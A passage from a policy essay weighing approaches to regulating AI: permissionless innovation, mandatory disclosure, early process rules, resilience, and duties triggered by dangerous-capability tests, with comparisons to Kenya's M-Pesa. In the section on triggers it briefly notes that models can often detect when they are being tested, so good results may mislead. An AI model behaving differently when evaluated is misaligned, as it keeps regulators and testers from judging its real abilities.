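People remember all of these cases, like Kenya's, for their outcomes, so they aren't a fair sample. Governments have also sometimes acted too soon. Chesterman writes that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001. A fair sample would start with technologies at launch, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and count how often waiting worked. Without such a sample, Kenya and thalidomide show only that waiting can work under certain conditions and can cause harm when those conditions are missing.

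### Permit first and correct later

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for decades that innovators should not need prior approval. He calls this permissionless innovation in the institute's *Weekend Interview* and contrasts it with a "mother, may I" approach to policy. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and use targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. His running list of publications (Thierer 2022) includes 2025 comments on a "learning period moratorium" for AI regulation, meaning a pause in rule-making.

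Thierer's best argument is that companies with resources will get through the paperwork of compliance and others won't. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, he quoted the line that "paperwork favors the powerful". He told another House committee that American developers risked being squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" of European rules and a "Sacramento Effect" of state ones.

Europe may be weaker evidence than Thierer suggests. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) describe the findings on European technology rules as mixed. They find more consistent evidence that uncertainty about rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. A long pause with no rules could therefore hurt the newcomers Thierer wants to protect if they spend it guessing what rules will follow.

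A deeper problem with Thierer's test is that some dangers give no warning and can look distant until they cause a disaster. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those flights reassured engineers and contributed to their neglect of safety warnings. Thierer could reply that regulators can imagine endless disasters, and that a government that acted on all of them would block nearly everything. That is a good reply to vague fears, but it is much less persuasive once tests show that a particular model has a dangerous ability. At that point, his own rule might allow the government to act.

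The mobile money record supports Thierer's view on who should be allowed to enter a market. Nigeria and Ghana lost years by deciding in advance that phone companies should not be in charge. But Safaricom asked for permission before launching M-Pesa and accepted conditions, so M-Pesa was not an example of permissionless innovation. The Kenyan business that came closest to Thierer's ideal was app lending, which needed no approval from the central bank and left millions of people with bad credit records.

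### Require disclosure first

Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had just vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI bill. They recommend "trust but verify", under which developers would publish their safety practices and test results, and outside researchers could check them without fear of being sued. Employees who reported problems would have legal protection, and a public body would collect reports of harm.

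The case for disclosure rests on an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international report on AI safety for a problem much like Collingridge's. Disclosure eases the dilemma because it produces evidence for later rules and is a small burden compared with limits on what a company can build. Companies already have much of the information they would have to disclose. For reports of harm, its supporters suggest starting with a narrow list of events, so that trivial reports don't bury serious ones, and widening it as regulators learn.

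Knowing about a danger does not stop it, however. A regulator might receive excellent reports about a model whose weights are already public. Companies may also choose what to reveal, as cigarette makers did. Bommasani and colleagues accept both points. They say transparency is not enough without independent checks, and they count predictions and simulations as evidence, arguing that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. They don't settle how much evidence should trigger a strict limit.

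M-Pesa's history supports early reporting. The monthly returns gave Kenya's central bank a record of growth from the third month after launch, and starting them later would have left a permanent gap in that record. But it was the trust account that kept customers' money safe, and the AI disclosure laws have no equivalent.

### Act before there is proof

Casper and colleagues object to making regulation wait for evidence, partly because the evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively, some harms are hard to measure, and much AI research depends on industry money. They quote from tobacco and fossil fuel debates in which calls for more research served to postpone action. They also criticize an earlier article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which argued that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They say its proposed milestones were too vague and that it did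 not disclose the business ties of five of its authors.

Their own proposal is milder than this suggests. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They write that poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list 15 process rules, such as registering frontier models, commissioning independent risk assessments and documenting how to shut a model down. By their count, the EU had nine in place in February 2025 and the United States had one. American states have since added several. They and Bommasani's group now agree on most of what governments should do about disclosure.

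Some critics say that such duties would burden developers or lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised many of the same steps, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers to pass them. The second answer is stronger. The first covers only large companies, so it helps Thierer's case about small ones unless the duties exempt them.

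Kolt and colleagues go further and would sometimes impose substantive limits early. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing a border helps only before the disease has spread. When many products depend on one model, a fault in it can spread to all of them and then to other systems, such as water or power. The harm from delay may then multiply and grow faster than the burden of precautions, which only adds up. They suggest, for example, that if early results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) reveal a dangerous ability, a regulator should tighten safety standards without waiting for the final report.

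This depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose a fault in a widely used AI system has done $1 million of damage, and the total doubles every month until someone intervenes. A precaution that would prevent all further damage costs $2 million a month.

| Time | Total damage if the fault exists | Expected damage if the chance of a fault is 10% | Cost of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $64 million | $6.4 million | $12 million |
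| 10 months | $1,024 million | $102 million | $20 million |

The precaution costs more than it saves if people would notice and fix the fault within six months, but it is worth about five times its cost if they would take ten months. The argument for acting early is therefore strong only when damage spreads fast and people would be slow to contain it.

The usual objection to precaution is that it gives up the benefits of new technology. Kolt and colleagues reply that they would reserve it for risks that could spread quickly through connected systems, and would revise the rules as information arrives. But mobile money shows that the harm from early restrictions can compound too, because a payment network that starts late also misses the users whom its early users would have attracted. Regulators may also be slow to revise a rule that fails, as Nigeria's central bank was. An early limit on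 AI would be easier to defend if it expired on a fixed date unless the government renewed it.

### Build resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that governments can rely on controlling the models. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They would therefore put more effort into society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence. For example, hospitals could keep working backups in case of a cyberattack, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences.

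They also think there will be time to adapt, because organisations change more slowly than technology. Two of them had made a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They criticise both people who focus on slowing AI down and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so they would ask how to make the trials quicker without making them less safe.

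Resilience helps even if the forecasts are wrong, since a hospital with good backups is safer from ordinary criminals too. But institutions that are slow to adopt AI may also be too slow to defend themselves. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need years to replace its software. Early internet security is a discouraging precedent, because people knew about many weaknesses for decades without fixing them. Kapoor and colleagues can answer that this is why institutions need reform now, and that limits on developers won't help much if equally capable models are available elsewhere. The second point is convincing for abilities that are already widespread, but weaker for a new ability that only one or two companies have, because even a few months' delay would give defenders time to prepare.

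The trust account was a form of resilience. It protected customers from several dangers at once, so the central bank did not have to predict whether Safaricom would make bad loans or go bankrupt. But the account did nothing for borrowers and did not stop one company from dominating the market.

### Duties that tighten with capability

Conditional permission could combine parts of all four positions. A developer could release ordinary models after meeting basic disclosure duties. If tests showed that a model had a specified dangerous ability, the developer would face stricter duties, such as tighter security, outside review or a ban on publishing the model's weights. People could agree on these stricter duties even if they disagree about when AI will become dangerous.

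Safaricom sought new approval before each extension of M-Pesa. It could do so because it chose when to add a service, whereas an AI developer may discover a new ability only after training the model.

AI companies have already tried setting capability triggers for themselves. Bommasani and colleagues describe how Anthropic set a trigger for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025 it warned that its next model might reach that level. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That caution was sensible, but Anthropic had written the trigger, run the tests and interpreted the results itself. Another company under commercial pressure might take a similarly uncertain result as grounds for not adding safeguards.

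A law would need a trigger that someone else can check. The table adapts the criteria that Bommasani and colleagues propose for judging thresholds.

| Trigger | When the developer knows the result | Who else can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training, as an estimate | Companies that run or monitor the data centres | A poor guide to danger that soon becomes outdated |
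| Score on a test of dangerous abilities | After training | Outside testers with access to the model | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Number of users | After release | Regulators, though barely for released weights | Comes too late for an irreversible release |

Bommasani and colleagues advise using computing power only as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A test of those models' abilities would then determine which duties apply. The test would have to take place before the company published the weights and, for the worst dangers, before staff used the model widely. Models can often detect that they are being tested, so a good result may be misleading. A company might also test half-heartedly to avoid finding abilities that would bring more duties.

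For these reasons, the developer should not decide whether the trigger applies. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that companies may conclude that a rule doesn't cover them. The government could set the trigger and revise it regularly, and outside testers could choose their own methods. The EU already has part of this arrangement. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, but a scientific panel can alert regulators to dangerous models below that threshold.

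How a government pays the testers also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private regulators to check AI companies. In the model, paying these regulators only when they catch a violation discourages them from spending money on better tests. Companies can see how good their regulator is, and many behave safely when it is good, so a good regulator catches nobody and earns nothing.

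Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose good testing costs a regulator 1 per company and the government pays it 2. A good regulator whose companies behave safely earns 1. A careless one spends nothing, but its companies take risks, and it loses its payment when the government finds out. If the government never finds out, the careless regulator earns 2 and has no reason to improve.

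The government would therefore still need its own experts to find what private testers had missed. Kenya's central bank got away with letting M-Pesa's software developer assess the system, because the system was sound. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's own tests would be taking a similar chance, with much more at stake if the tests were wrong.
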